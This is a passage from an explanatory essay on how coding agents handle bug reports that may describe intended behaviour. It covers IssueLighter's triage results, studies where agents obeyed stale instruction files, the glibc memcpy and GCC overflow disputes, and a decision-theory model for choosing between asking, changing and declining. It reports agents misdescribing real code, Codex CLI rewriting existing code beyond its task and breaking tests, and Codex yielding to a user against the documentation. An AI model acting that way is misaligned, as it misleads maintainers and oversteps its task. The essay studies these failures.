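Only 11% of the confirmed false claims referred to the wrong thing or to something that does not exist. More than half described real code incorrectly. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a validation method to a project's cache settings and said that the program would call it when loading its configuration. The program validated only the top-level sections of the configuration, so it never called the method and accepted the invalid settings the task was meant to exclude. Such a claim is hard to catch by reading because everything it names exists.

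These errors matter for works-as-designed reports because an agent that declines to change the code has to tell the reporter what the code does. If the agent is wrong, it confidently describes behaviour that doesn't exist. A quick test can prevent this. In another of the 400 runs, Qwen3.8 assumed that a library would treat version 5.4 as equal to 5.4.0, wrote a check, and corrected itself when the check failed.

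Wang and colleagues recommend checks of this kind. An agent makes roughly 190 claims per task and cannot check them all, but it doesn't need to, because 97% of the successful runs contained false claims, most of them harmless. However, two thirds of the 188 failed patches could be traced to at least one false claim, so the agent should test the claims that its answer depends on.

### IssueLighter

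IssueLighter, the agent that Ran and colleagues tested on reports to pandas, scikit-learn and mypy, automates much of this investigation. It receives a report's title, text and creation time, but not the discussion that followed. It first sorts the report into one of six types: bug, enhancement, documentation, installation, spam, or continuous integration (the project's automatic builds and tests). Each type has its own series of checks, and the agent can combine them if a report falls between types.

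The agent works in a container, an isolated environment that holds the project's source code and tools for switching versions and installing dependencies. It uses the version named in the report or, failing that, the last commit before the report. In each round, the model writes a short analysis and then either issues commands or gives a verdict with reasons. It receives the output of its commands before the next round and must give a verdict after at most nine rounds. With GPT-5, the agent needed 2.8 rounds on average.

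For a bug report, the checks go in this order:

1. Try to reproduce the problem. If this fails, judge the report invalid because nobody can reproduce it.
2. Try the latest version. If the problem has gone, judge the report invalid because it is out of date.
3. If the problem remains, study the code's behaviour and the documentation. Decide whether the project has a defect or whether the cause is a user's misunderstanding, another project's software, or a limitation that the developers cannot remove.

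The first rule is harsh, given how often AI tools fail to reproduce real bugs.

The researchers tested IssueLighter on 442 of the 520 reports in their dataset, having set the others aside as examples for one of the competing methods. With GPT-5, IssueLighter judged 96.2% correctly. GPT-5 alone scored 78.5% when it had the same criteria in its prompt but could not run anything. Most of the difference came from invalid reports, of which IssueLighter identified 93.6% and GPT-5 alone 63.8%. IssueLighter was less accurate with Grok 4 (88.0%) and Qwen3 (85.3%).

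The ablations, in which the researchers removed parts of the system, suggest that the separate checks for each type of report and the list of 13 causes of invalidity contributed more than the ability to run code. Without the checks, accuracy with GPT-5 fell to 82.5%. When the researchers also removed the list, it fell to 76.5%, slightly below the prompt that could not run anything. This stripped-down agent could still execute commands, but it identified only 55% of the invalid reports. It probably reproduced the behaviour and took this as proof of a bug, which would lead it to wrongly accept every works-as-designed report.

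With GPT-5, IssueLighter cost about 4.5 cents and took two minutes per report, compared with 1.9 cents and 23 seconds for the prompt alone. Rebuilding the project's environment took about 70 seconds of that time, and an agent already working in the repository could skip that step.

The 96.2% score would probably be lower on other projects. The researchers derived their list of causes from the same invalid reports they later used for testing, and all three projects are popular Python libraries whose maintainers explain their decisions clearly. The score also covers only the verdict, not the reason for it. In a sample of 100 reports that IssueLighter correctly judged invalid, its reason matched the human annotators' exactly in 69 cases and partly in 28.

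Ran and colleagues went through the 17 reports that IssueLighter got wrong with GPT-5. In seven, it missed or misread important information. In three, it did not recognise a design decision that nobody had documented. In three more, it ignored practical engineering concerns. In two, it failed to reproduce the reported behaviour because of differences in the environment or dependencies. In the last two, it was wrong about whether the project or one of its dependencies should make the fix.

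The three undocumented decisions are the most relevant here, and probably the hardest to avoid. Better searching would help when the agent has overlooked a passage in the manual, but when the decision exists only in a maintainer's memory, the agent has to ask someone.

Maintainers can also be wrong about their own software. In four cases, IssueLighter's evidence led them to merge fixes by showing facts that nobody had raised in the original discussions, such as a mismatch between the documentation and the actual release, or inconsistent behaviour in the code. A report that seems to describe intended behaviour can therefore describe a real defect, and an agent with new evidence should present it even if the maintainers have already closed the report.

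It should do so modestly, though. The published scores imply that 14 of IssueLighter's 17 errors were invalid reports it classified as valid. Its disagreement with a maintainer is a good reason to look again, but doesn't prove the maintainer was wrong.

### When the sources disagree

Evidence sometimes conflicts, and coding agents tend to resolve such conflicts in favour of written instructions. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026) set up tasks where a written standard and working code disagreed. The agents followed the standard in all 39 trials, even when this meant writing worse code.

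Xu and Wu (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*. Many projects have an instruction file, often named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which an agent loads at the start of each session. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which this file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require `print` for messages while the code used a logging library. Each kind of conflict appeared in both directions, so that a model's own preferences would not decide the result.

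Two agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, then added a feature to each project. In the 160 runs without further guidance, 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file, while Codex CLI mentioned it in two. Codex CLI also rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its runs, and 17 of those rewrites broke the project's original tests.

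In another 160 runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's instruction file. It told the agent to follow the existing code wherever the documentation disagreed with it, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. Both agents reported conflicts in every run, neither rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

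Xu and Wu attribute the agents' original behaviour to training. The model receives the instruction file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to give tool output less authority, so that malicious text hidden in a file cannot take control of an agent. The results fit this explanation but do not prove it, since a clear instruction to prefer the code might work whatever the cause was.

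Their instruction to follow the code is not a safe rule for bug reports. In all 40 projects the file was out of date by design, so following the code was always right. In a bug report, the code may be wrong, and an agent that always follows it would dismiss every real bug as a documentation error. Their instruction to list inconsistencies is useful whether the code or the documentation is wrong.

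A better way to resolve a conflict is to find out which source somebody last changed on purpose. For 13 days after the company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building interfaces, one of its instruction files for agents still listed version 18. An agent that checked the commit history would have seen that the code was newer and the change deliberate.

A third possibility is that the rule describes a goal. Ghimire and Damian (2026), in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, checked instruction files from 3,346 open-source projects. They estimate that only 2.2% of statements about file and folder locations were wrong. But of 184 rules about which parts of a program may depend on which, existing code already broke 33 (18%) on the day they were written. Many of these rules describe the structure a team wants, so a conflict with old code does not necessarily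 mean that the code has a bug or that the rule is out of date.

The reporter's account can also conflict with the other sources. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) describes a small test in which a user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In all six of its replies, Codex went along with the user without mentioning the contradiction, which Claude Code never did. Six replies are very few, but Xu and Wu found a similar difference in how often the two agents mention conflicts.

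Some conflicts and gaps will remain. The agent should write them down, and keep what it observed apart from what it read and what it could not find out. For midnight in 2012, its notes could have looked like this:

- **Observed:** `time(0, 0)` counts as false in the reported version and in the latest one.
- **Statements that agree:** the manual defines a time as false when its minutes minus its UTC offset come to zero. The test suite asserts the same for midnight.
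- **Evidence against:** date and datetime objects are always true, and time objects do not support arithmetic.
- **Unclear:** the manual could mean that 00:00:01 is false, but the code treats it as true.
- **Not settled by the repository:** whether any program relies on this behaviour, and whether programmers who write `if t:` expect it.

Filling in the last entry required a search of other people's programs and a decision by someone with authority over the specification. Reading more of Python's own repository would not have been enough.

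## Who decides what the software should do

Even when an agent knows what the code does and what the project intended, people may want different things from the software. A works-as-designed report usually involves four parties. The reporter wants the complaint dealt with. Other users mostly want the software to keep working as it does now, and few of them will see the report. The maintainers have to support whatever they accept, often for years. The person running the agent may be a maintainer clearing a backlog, or a user who needs one program working by the end of the day.

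### What requirements engineering offers

Requirements engineering is the study of how to find out what people need from software and write it down. It has methods for conflicts like these, but most are designed for an analyst who can interview people and call meetings.

An analyst usually starts by identifying the stakeholders, meaning everyone who can affect the software or is affected by it. In 1999 Helen Sharp, Anthony Finkelstein and Galal Galal suggested starting with users, developers, legislators and decision-makers, then working outwards to the people who deal with each group. In StakeNet, a method that Soo Ling Lim and colleagues published in 2010, the analyst asks each known stakeholder to recommend others. Both methods need people to ask, but an agent in an issue thread mostly hears from people with a complaint, because users who are content with the behaviour have no reason to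 open the report.

Finkelstein, Bashar Nuseibeh and colleagues developed the idea of viewpoints in the early 1990s. The analyst keeps a separate partial description for each party, with a named owner, and checks the descriptions against each other using explicit rules, rather than merging everyone's wishes into one specification. Nuseibeh and Steve Easterbrook later argued that a team need not remove every inconsistency it finds, and can instead ignore it, postpone dealing with it, work around it or reduce it. An agent can likewise record a disagreement and leave it open, but it has only the reporter's description to work from because the other users haven't written theirs.

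In Barry Boehm's WinWin negotiation method, each party lists its "win conditions", the results it needs to count the project a success. Where two conditions conflict, the parties record an issue, propose options and agree on one. They have finished when agreements cover every win condition and no issue is open. This requires the parties to be present and able to make commitments. An agent can easily propose options, but it cannot promise that a maintainer will support one for ten years.

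Crowd-based requirements engineering replaces interviews with data from large numbers of users, such as app reviews, forum posts and records of which features people use. It needs a lot of feedback, but many open-source projects collect no usage data. An agent can count the duplicates of a report, which gives some evidence of how many people have the problem but none of how many people a change would hurt.

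### Hyrum's law

Hyrum's law, an observation by Google software engineer Hyrum Wright, is that once an interface has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whether or not it is guaranteed in the documentation. These behaviours include the order of results, the wording of error messages and the time a call takes. If an agent rewords a confusing error message to satisfy the person who reported it, it may break a program that searches for the old words, and the project's tests won't detect this because that program is outside the project.

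The law is a rule of thumb. Taken literally, it would forbid every change, including ordinary bug fixes. It is most useful as a warning about scale. The same edit is much riskier in a library with a million users than in an internal tool with five users who are available to answer questions.

### glibc's memcpy

The GNU C library (glibc) supplies basic functions to most programs on most Linux systems. Its `memcpy` function copies a block of bytes from one place in memory to another. The C standard leaves the result undefined if the two places overlap, and provides `memmove` for that case.

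On 29 September 2010 a user of the Linux distribution Fedora reported distorted sound from websites that used Adobe's Flash plugin (JCHuynh (2010), in *Strange sound on mp3 flash website*). People first suspected the sound driver. A month later Michael Young, another user, swapped versions of glibc and found that the trouble began with one update. That update included a faster `memcpy`, which copied some blocks backwards. Sitsofe Wheeler then ran Flash under Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, and found that it called `memcpy` on overlapping blocks.

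In that call, Flash copied 1,280 bytes to an address 1,024 bytes lower, so the last 256 bytes of the destination were also the first 256 bytes of the source. A forward copy reads those bytes before overwriting them and gives the correct result, but a backward copy overwrites them first, so a fifth of the copied block is wrong.

Andreas Schwab, who maintained glibc for Fedora, replied "Tell adobe" and closed the report as not a bug. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, had the same distorted sound and objected. He wrote that kernel developers have a strict rule against regressions. If programs come to depend on an unintended side effect of an interface, they try to keep those programs working unless there is a major reason not to. He later gave security problems and major redesigns as examples of such reasons.

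Both sides agreed that Flash had a bug, but disagreed about who should bear the consequences. Torvalds's best argument was that the affected users had not written Flash and could not fix it. They saw only that a Fedora upgrade had broken their sound. Even careful developers would have missed the mistake, because `memcpy` had given the right result for years. In the reader comments on LWN's *Glibc change exposing bugs* (2010), one developer added that interfaces should be hard to misuse, and `memcpy` is easy to misuse.

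The other side's best argument was that a written specification lets people improve software without inspecting every program that uses it. Jakub Jelinek, a glibc developer, pointed out that the C standard had long left the behaviour of overlapping copies undefined and that glibc promised compatibility only to correctly written programs. If developers must preserve everything a library happens to do, they can hardly change it, and programs that rely on its unspecified behaviour will fail on other systems. Another commenter, Siarhei Siamashka, worried that "safe because glibc is known to work this way" would become an accepted excuse for not fixing bugs.

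The strength of each argument depends on how much speed glibc would have lost by staying compatible. Ma Ling, an Intel engineer, reported that the new code was up to twice as fast for copies under 128 bytes and up to 1.5 times as fast at 1,024 bytes on one processor. Torvalds timed his own simple forward copy at 1,280 bytes and found it slightly faster than glibc's when the data was already in the processor's cache. Neither test measured the loss from staying compatible, because glibc could have checked for overlap first and kept backward copying for separate blocks. Torvalds estimated that this check would take one or two processor cycles, but he published no timing of it. If he was right, glibc broke working programs for almost no benefit, and it would have been better to follow the kernel's rule here.

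His proposed fix, making `memcpy` do exactly what `memmove` does, had a Hyrum's law problem too, because no version of the function could preserve everything that somebody might have relied on. One commenter pointed out that a program could use an overlapping forward copy to fill memory with a repeating pattern such as "abcabcabc". `memmove` would copy the original bytes instead, so the pattern would not repeat.

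The dispute also showed that it can be hard to tell who decides. In *Fixing the glibc adobe flash incompatibility*, the Fedora developer jwrdegoede asked the distribution's steering committee to step in. A committee member then asked the glibc maintainers to reconsider, but added that they had the right to close the report again. Adam Williamson of Fedora explained that no one in the project could order a maintainer to treat a bug as urgent, and that significant changes to glibc belonged with glibc's own developers.

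Torvalds reported it in glibc's bug tracker in February 2011, as bug 12518 (Sourceware, 2011). Ulrich Drepper, glibc's lead developer, harshly criticised the programmers responsible but proposed a compromise that used symbol versioning. Symbol versioning lets a shared library contain several versions of a function under one name. When a developer builds a program, the linker records which version it uses, and the system supplies that version whenever the program runs.

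Under the compromise, programs built before glibc 2.14 use the old `memcpy`, which now has the safe behaviour of `memmove`. Programs built against 2.14 or later use the fast version and must not use it to copy between overlapping regions of memory. Flash worked again without Adobe or its users doing anything. H.J. Lu wrote the patch, and the developers had marked the report as fixed by 8 April 2011.

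Critics on Sourceware objected that a faulty program would break again as soon as somebody recompiled it. Drepper answered that anyone who rebuilds a program without retesting it is acting irresponsibly. Torvalds replied that testing would often miss the fault, because glibc chose a different `memcpy` for different processors. A developer could test thoroughly on one machine and ship a program that failed on another. Torvalds's objection is a good one, and the compromise did not address it.

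The direction of copying also affected at least one program that broke no rule. In 2013 Tudor Bosman reported that backward copying slowed down a program that copied files through memory. The program had notified the operating system that it would read each file from start to end, and the system had prepared for that. The program's blocks did not overlap, so its copying was correct, but its speed depended on a copying direction that the documentation had never promised.

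### GCC and the missing overflow checks

GCC is a widely used compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. On 15 January 2007, felix-gcc reported in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away* that GCC was deleting a security check. The check, `assert(a + 100 > a)`, was meant to stop the program if adding 100 to `a` went past the largest number an `int` can hold. On ordinary processors such a sum wraps round to a negative number, which would make the comparison false and stop the program.

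The C standard leaves signed integer overflow undefined, so a compiler may assume it never happens. If it never happens, `a + 100` is always greater than `a`, so the check can never fail and GCC removes it to save time.

Andrew Pinski, a GCC developer, closed the report as invalid four minutes after it arrived. He suggested using unsigned integers, or the compiler option `-fwrapv`, which makes signed integers wrap round as the reporter expected. felix-gcc reopened the report, and over the next week it was closed 13 times and reopened 12 times. It was closed as "wontfix" eight times, "invalid" four times and "duplicate" once, although the developers' position hardly changed.

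felix-gcc was often abusive but had a serious case. Other people had written the vulnerable code, and attackers could exploit it once GCC removed the check. GCC's developers had an obligation to the programs that depended on GCC as well as to the standard. They had made other risky optimisations optional, and could make this one optional too. felix-gcc also timed several programs with and without `-fwrapv` and found almost no difference, so the optimisation seemed to have little benefit.

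Pinski's best argument was that turning on `-fwrapv` for everyone would be unfair to programmers who had followed the rules, because it would slow down their programs to protect the programs of those who had not. A programmer can follow the rules by testing for overflow before it happens, for example with `a > INT_MAX - 100`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest `int`. Another developer, Ian Lance Taylor, said that other people had measured a slowdown on SPEC, a standard set of benchmarks. felix-gcc's tests on a few programs could not rule that out.

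Richard Guenther, a GCC developer, and felix-gcc even disagreed about whether GCC's behaviour was new. Both ran the same 2001 version of the compiler, but the check worked for felix-gcc and disappeared for Guenther. A third person noticed that only Guenther had turned on optimisation. Then felix-gcc replied that GCC 4.1 removed the check even without optimisation, which was a more precise complaint than the original.

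GCC did not change the default. Tom Tromey, another GCC developer, explained that the project would not settle the question in a bug report, however often anyone reopened it, because such decisions belonged on the mailing list. Guninski (2019) found in *Controversy and exploitability of gcc issue 30475 |assert(int+100 > int)|* that GCC still removed the check twelve years later. Marjamäki (2021), commenting on the same bug report, *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, called using a flag "totally acceptable".

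The `-fwrapv` option only helps people who know about the problem. Another participant in felix-gcc's thread asked who would check the existing code, or add the option to the build files of about 15,000 packages in a Linux distribution. The only suggestion was a code-scanning service. Flash's users could be protected automatically because their programs recorded the glibc version they were built for. Source code usually has no record of how its author expected integers to overflow, so GCC could not protect old code in a comparable way.

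### Between fixing and refusing

These disputes lasted so long partly because people argued over whether to reverse a change or reject the complaint. The threads contain at least five other remedies, and an agent that knows them can offer a maintainer more than those two options.

**An option** leaves the default alone and lets people who object to it choose something else. Lu first suggested an environment variable that would switch a program from `memcpy` to `memmove`. Options take more work than they seem to, because maintainers have to keep every setting working. Pinski recommended `-ftrapv`, which should stop a program when an integer overflows, but another commenter replied that it was broken. `-fwrapv` also disabled more optimisations than necessary, as Guenther partly conceded while working on a fix.

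**Versioned behaviour** gives old programs the old behaviour and new programs the new one. It is the best remedy for people who will never read the report, but it needs a reliable record of what each program expects. Web services often get this record from a version number in their addresses.

**A warning** keeps the behaviour and alerts developers that they are relying on something unsafe. Torvalds wanted a debugging mode for `memcpy` that reported overlaps. Felipe Contreras built a version of glibc that crashed programs when they made overlapping copies, and it soon stopped two components of his Fedora system, including PulseAudio, which handles sound. Until then, some people had treated this as a problem with proprietary software. These checks find faults only in code that runs, so a rarely used feature can stay broken for years.

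Deprecation gives users a warning and a deadline before a behaviour changes. One commenter on Sourceware proposed keeping overlapping copies safe at first, then making newly built programs crash on them in version 2.14, and removing the checks in 2.15. The developers did not adopt this plan. GCC had once done something similar by accident. According to Pinski, version 2.95 introduced an optimisation that broke existing code, and version 2.95.2 turned it off by default while people repaired their programs.

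Clearer documentation is the easiest remedy, but it doesn't change existing programs. According to the Linux manual page for `memcpy`, the memory areas "should not overlap". One commenter read "should" as advice, and another replied by quoting POSIX, an operating system standard that leaves the behaviour undefined when the areas overlap. Replacing "should" could have prevented that exchange, but it would not have fixed Flash.

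The right remedy depends mostly on who can act. An option may be enough if the affected people build the software themselves, but people who only run finished programs need a remedy that works without their help.

### Bugs that agents find and bugs that maintainers fix

An agent might try to avoid all this by predicting what maintainers would want. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *PROBE* on how well agents' priorities match maintainers'. They took 20 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories as they stood on 1 January 2025, and collected 2,457 existing bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Then they asked agents running ten different models to search the old code for bugs.

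The best run found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers went on to fix. In the most precise run, only 8.1% of the agent's findings matched one of those fixes. With stronger models and longer reasoning, the agent found more of the bugs that maintainers fixed, mainly because it reported more bugs overall.

Most of the other findings were probably real bugs. A panel of models tried to reproduce each finding in a sample with realistic input, and judged about 85% to be valid. As one check, a person graded 180 findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with the panel on 93% of the cases where both reached a conclusion.

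The agents tended to report different kinds of bug from those the maintainers fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support (18.0%, against 7.7% for the agents). They also fixed more bugs that appear only in a particular environment or when somebody looks at the output. Paina and colleagues suggest that people tend to notice failures while using the software, whereas agents mostly read the code.

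These figures do not show that maintainers would reject the agents' findings, since nobody asked them. Some bugs go unfixed because maintainers don't know about them or lack the time. Paina and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor of maintainers' fixes over the next five to ten years would score only 26% to 47% on precision, because many of those fixes have not been made yet. The best agent scored well below that. The reference set also contains errors, since a manual check of 100 bugs rejected 12.

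An agent can be right about a defect without knowing whether the project wants to spend effort on it. For works-as-designed reports, asking a second agent is therefore a poor substitute for asking a maintainer, since several agents can agree with each other and still be wrong about what the project wants. For a typical kind of bug, repeated runs of one model overlapped with each other about six times as much as they did with the maintainers' fixes, and other models tended to find the same bugs too.

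### What an agent may settle alone

An agent doesn't need anyone's permission to establish facts. Young and Wheeler had no authority over glibc, but they did the most useful work in the Fedora thread by finding the update and the faulty call. An agent could have found both, and could also have noticed that felix-gcc and Guenther were using different compiler settings.

A coding agent can also repair code that clearly violates an undisputed specification, if its task includes making fixes. The maintainers have already decided what the code should do, and they can still review the patch.

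Beyond that, the agent's authority comes from the person running it and goes no further than that person's. Users can tell an agent to add `-fwrapv` to their own project, or to load a different `memcpy` on their own computer, as Torvalds did to restore his sound, but they cannot authorise a new default for everyone else. Even a local workaround can become a problem when it is shared. One person in the Fedora thread uploaded a repaired copy of the Flash plugin, but other users soon found that they could not open the file, apparently because Adobe's licence did not allow redistribution.

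A reporter's comment does not give the agent more authority either, however urgent or well argued it is. felix-gcc may have been right about the danger, but reopening the report 12 times did not change who could decide.

A maintainer must decide whether to make a change that would alter documented behaviour, change a default, or break programs that rely on undocumented behaviour. A maintainer must also decide whether to add an option or announce a deprecation, since both commit the project to future work. If the person running the agent is a maintainer with authority over that part of the project, their clear instruction is enough. Otherwise the agent should find out where the project makes such decisions. For GCC this was a mailing list, and for Fedora's `memcpy` it was another project's tracker.

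The agent can still make the decision easier by preparing a patch for one of the remedies, listing who would gain and who might lose, and leaving the patch unmerged. In the `memcpy` case, an agent could have explained that old programs were failing, that their users could not fix them, and that symbol versioning could protect them while still giving new programs the faster code. Matthew Garrett asked about symbol versioning in the Fedora thread six weeks after the first complaint, but glibc's developers did not adopt it until the following spring.

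## Choosing between asking, inferring, changing and declining

An agent that has investigated a report often still doesn't know whether the maintainers would want a change, but it has to respond anyway. An unwanted change can break other people's programs, a refusal can leave a real problem in place, and a question takes up somebody's time. In decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, the standard method is to pick the response with the smallest expected loss, which is the sum of its possible losses, each multiplied by its probability.

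### The calculation

It needs four quantities:

- p is the probability that the maintainers would want the change.
- Lc is the loss from making a change they don't want.
- Lh is the loss from holding back when they would have wanted the change.
- q is the cost of a question, including the wait for an answer.

| Response | Loss if the maintainers want the change | Loss if they do not |
|---|---|---|
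| Change the code | 0 | Lc |
| Decline | Lh | 0 |
| Ask, and get an answer that is certain to be right | q | q |

The expected loss is therefore (1 − p)Lc for changing the code, pLh for declining, and q for asking. Changing the code without asking beats declining when (1 − p)Lc is less than pLh, which rearranges to:

p > Lc / (Lc + Lh)

If an unwanted change and a wrong refusal are equally bad, the agent needs to be more than 50% sure that the maintainers want the change before making it. If an unwanted change is four times as bad, the agent needs to be more than 80% sure.

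All this assumes that the agent is allowed to make the change. If the person running the agent lacks the authority to make it, a high p does not give the agent that authority.

### A complaint about rounding

Suppose a billing library rounds amounts to the nearest cent and, as described in its manual, rounds exact halves to the even cent. A charge of 12.5 cents becomes 12, and a charge of 13.5 cents becomes 14. Programmers often choose this rule because always rounding halves up adds half a cent at every tie, which accumulates over many invoices. A customer whose spreadsheet rounds halves up expects 13 cents for the first charge, gets 12, and reports a bug.

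The maintainers' agent for handling such reports puts p at 0.3. Interrupting a maintainer with a question counts as one unit of loss, so q = 1. Changing the rule would alter every other customer's invoices, so Lc = 20. If the agent wrongly declines, this customer has to keep correcting totals by hand until somebody reconsiders, so Lh = 5. These figures are invented, but any project could make similar rough guesses.

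The expected losses are:

- change: 0.7 × 20 = 14
- decline: 0.3 × 5 = 1.5
- ask: 1

Asking is slightly better than declining, and changing the code is far worse than either. Changing would be better than declining only if p were above 20/25, or 0.8, and it is far below that.

With these losses, asking is the best response whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.95. If p is only 0.1, the losses are 18 for changing, 0.5 for declining and 1 for asking, so the agent should decline without asking. One in ten such refusals would be wrong, but asking every time would cause the maintainers a greater total loss than those mistakes.

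When a change is easy to undo, making it can be the best option. If Lc falls from 20 to 1 and p is still 0.3, changing the code has an expected loss of 0.7, compared with 1 for asking and 1.5 for declining. The agent should then make the change and tell the maintainers what it assumed.

But version control alone rarely makes Lc that low. A maintainer can revert a commit in seconds but may still be unable to recall a month of invoices. A loss of 1 is plausible if the change stays on a separate branch until a maintainer has looked at it. Even at Lc = 2, asking is better again, by 1 to 1.4.

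### When the answer may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the answer is certain to be right. Suppose instead that the maintainers are away and the agent can ask only a support engineer, who correctly predicts the maintainers' decision 80% of the time, whatever that decision would be.

The engineer will say "yes" correctly with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, and mistakenly with probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. A "yes" therefore raises p from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. This is still below the threshold of 0.8, so the agent should decline. It should also decline after a "no". Since the answer can't change what the agent does, asking the question only raises the expected loss, from 1.5 to 2.5.

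Let r be the engineer's reliability. A "yes" lifts p above 0.8 only if r is more than about 90%, and just above that point the answer barely reduces the expected loss. An agent that acts on the answer has an expected loss of 14(1 − r) from mistaken yeses and 1.5(1 − r) from mistaken noes, or 15.5(1 − r) in total. Declining without asking has an expected loss of 1.5. Asking adds a loss of 1, so it is better than declining only if the expected loss from mistakes is below 0.5, which requires r to be above about 97%.

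Asking someone who is right nine times out of ten is a waste of time here, because the maintainers probably don't want this change. A fair share of the yeses will therefore be mistakes, and each mistake carries a penalty of 20. If it can, the agent should ask the person who will make the decision. A badly worded question also lowers r, because the person may end up answering a different question.

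### Inference as cheap evidence

An agent can also get evidence about p by using the project's history and documentation to infer what the maintainers want. This usually takes much less effort than asking them. IssueLighter cost only a few cents per report, so it makes sense to infer first and then decide whether there is anything left to ask.

The agent can update p on new evidence with Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. At p = 0.3, the odds that the maintainers want the change are 3 to 7. Suppose the agent finds a two-year-old commit in which a maintainer switched the library from rounding halves up to rounding them to even and explained why. If such a commit is six times as likely to exist in a project that would refuse the change as in one that would accept it, the odds fall to 3 to 42, and p falls to about 0.07. The expected loss from declining is then about 0.33, and the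 agent has no reason to interrupt anyone.

The agent needs much stronger evidence to change the code than to decline. To change the rounding without asking, it needs p above 0.95. Starting from 0.3, that takes evidence about 44 times as likely if the maintainers want the change as if they don't. Declining becomes better than asking with evidence only 1.7 times as likely if they don't want the change as if they do. So in this case the agent can often find enough evidence to decline by reading, but rarely enough to change the code without asking. A maintainer's recent note announcing a switch to rounding halves up might be strong enough to justify the change.

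An agent can easily overcount its evidence. If the manual, a test and a changelog entry all record the same decision from the same week, they count as little more than one piece of evidence, and multiplying the odds for each as if they were independent would make the agent far too confident.

### The value of information

The expected value of perfect information is how much the expected loss would fall if the agent knew the truth before acting. Here it is the smaller of (1 − p)Lc and pLh, which is 1.5 in the rounding example. Asking whether the maintainers want the change cannot reduce the expected loss by more than that.

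Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used this idea to choose between clarifying questions. They collected about 77,000 posts from three technical help forums, each paired with a question someone had asked about it and the answer to that question. They built a neural network to rank possible questions by how useful the expected answer would be. When evaluated against expert judgments on 500 examples, it did significantly better than simpler methods. Whether to ask the top-ranked question at all still depends on q.

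In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort it imposes on the user. They tested it on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions carried a high penalty. None of these tasks is software maintenance, where the person who makes a request is often not the person who has to live with the result.

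Dong and colleagues criticise the alternative of using a fixed confidence threshold, such as "ask when less than 85% sure". Such a threshold ignores the size of the losses, as the rounding example shows. At p = 0.1 the agent is 90% sure that the maintainers would refuse, and it should decline. If the mismatch also made the customer's tax filings wrong, raising Lh from 5 to 50, the agent would be just as sure, but the losses would be 18 for changing, 5 for declining and 1 for asking, so it should ask. An agent using the 85% threshold would decline without asking in both cases.

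Another approach is to value a question by how much it reduces uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes this for agents that use tools, arguing that models otherwise prefer generic, safe questions that yield little information. The method is also meant to improve what the agent does afterwards, and it seems a reasonable way to get more pointed questions. But it can mislead an agent that uses it alone to decide whether to ask. The support engineer's answer would remove about a quarter of the agent's uncertainty about the maintainers (0.24 of 0.88 bits) but would still be useless, because the agent should decline whatever the answer is.

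*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows that a question's value equals its information gain if the agent's reward is only the reduction of its own uncertainty, asking carries no penalty, and the agent learns nothing by acting. In practice, questions take up a maintainer's time, and maintainers care about their invoices rather than the agent's uncertainty. The two measures also peak at different probabilities. A perfect answer provides the most information at p = 0.5, where it would be worth 2.5, but it is most valuable at the threshold of 0.8, where it would be worth 4.

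### Where the numbers go wrong

The least reliable number is p, because agents can report several kinds of confidence and it is easy to use the wrong one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) prompts a web-browsing agent to report its uncertainty about the request separately from its confidence in its next action. An uncertainty of 0 means that the goal has exactly one correct solution. An uncertainty of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, which the agent would have to guess.

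It is useful to distinguish uncertainty about the request from confidence in writing the patch, but neither number is p, which depends on whether the maintainers want the patch. The agent doesn't know that. The customer's request to round halves up is clear, so uncertainty about it is close to 0, and the agent can be almost certain that it knows how to write the patch. An agent that used either number in place of p would change everybody's invoices.

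Even an agent that estimates the right quantity may be badly calibrated, meaning that things it rates as 30% likely don't happen 30% of the time. The mismatch that Paina and colleagues found suggests that an agent's conviction that something is a bug is a poor estimate of p. How the project handled similar complaints is a better starting point.

Some errors in p do more harm than others. Suppose the true value is 0.3, so the agent should ask, with an expected loss of 1. If it estimates p at 0.1, it declines, and the expected loss rises to 1.5. If it estimates p at 0.96, it changes the code, and the expected loss rises to 14. An agent that is unsure of its estimate should work out how far off the estimate would have to be to change the decision, and be most suspicious of estimates that would let it edit without asking.

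The losses are also hard to add up because they fall on different people. Asking a question takes up the maintainers' time. A wrong refusal harms the customer who complained, while an unwanted change mostly harms other customers, who haven't heard of the report. Someone has to judge how many minutes of a maintainer's time are worth one customer's wrong invoice, which the formula doesn't determine.

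Those other customers are not in the thread, so an agent can easily leave out their losses. If it counted only the effort a maintainer would spend reverting the commit, it might put Lc at 1 and would then conclude that it should change the rounding immediately.

The value of q grows if many agents put questions to the same few maintainers. Too many questions can also make the answers worse. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) warned that asking users to confirm trivial actions could train them to confirm everything automatically. If a maintainer says "yes" to every question, the agent learns nothing from a "yes" about rounding, so p stays at 0.3.

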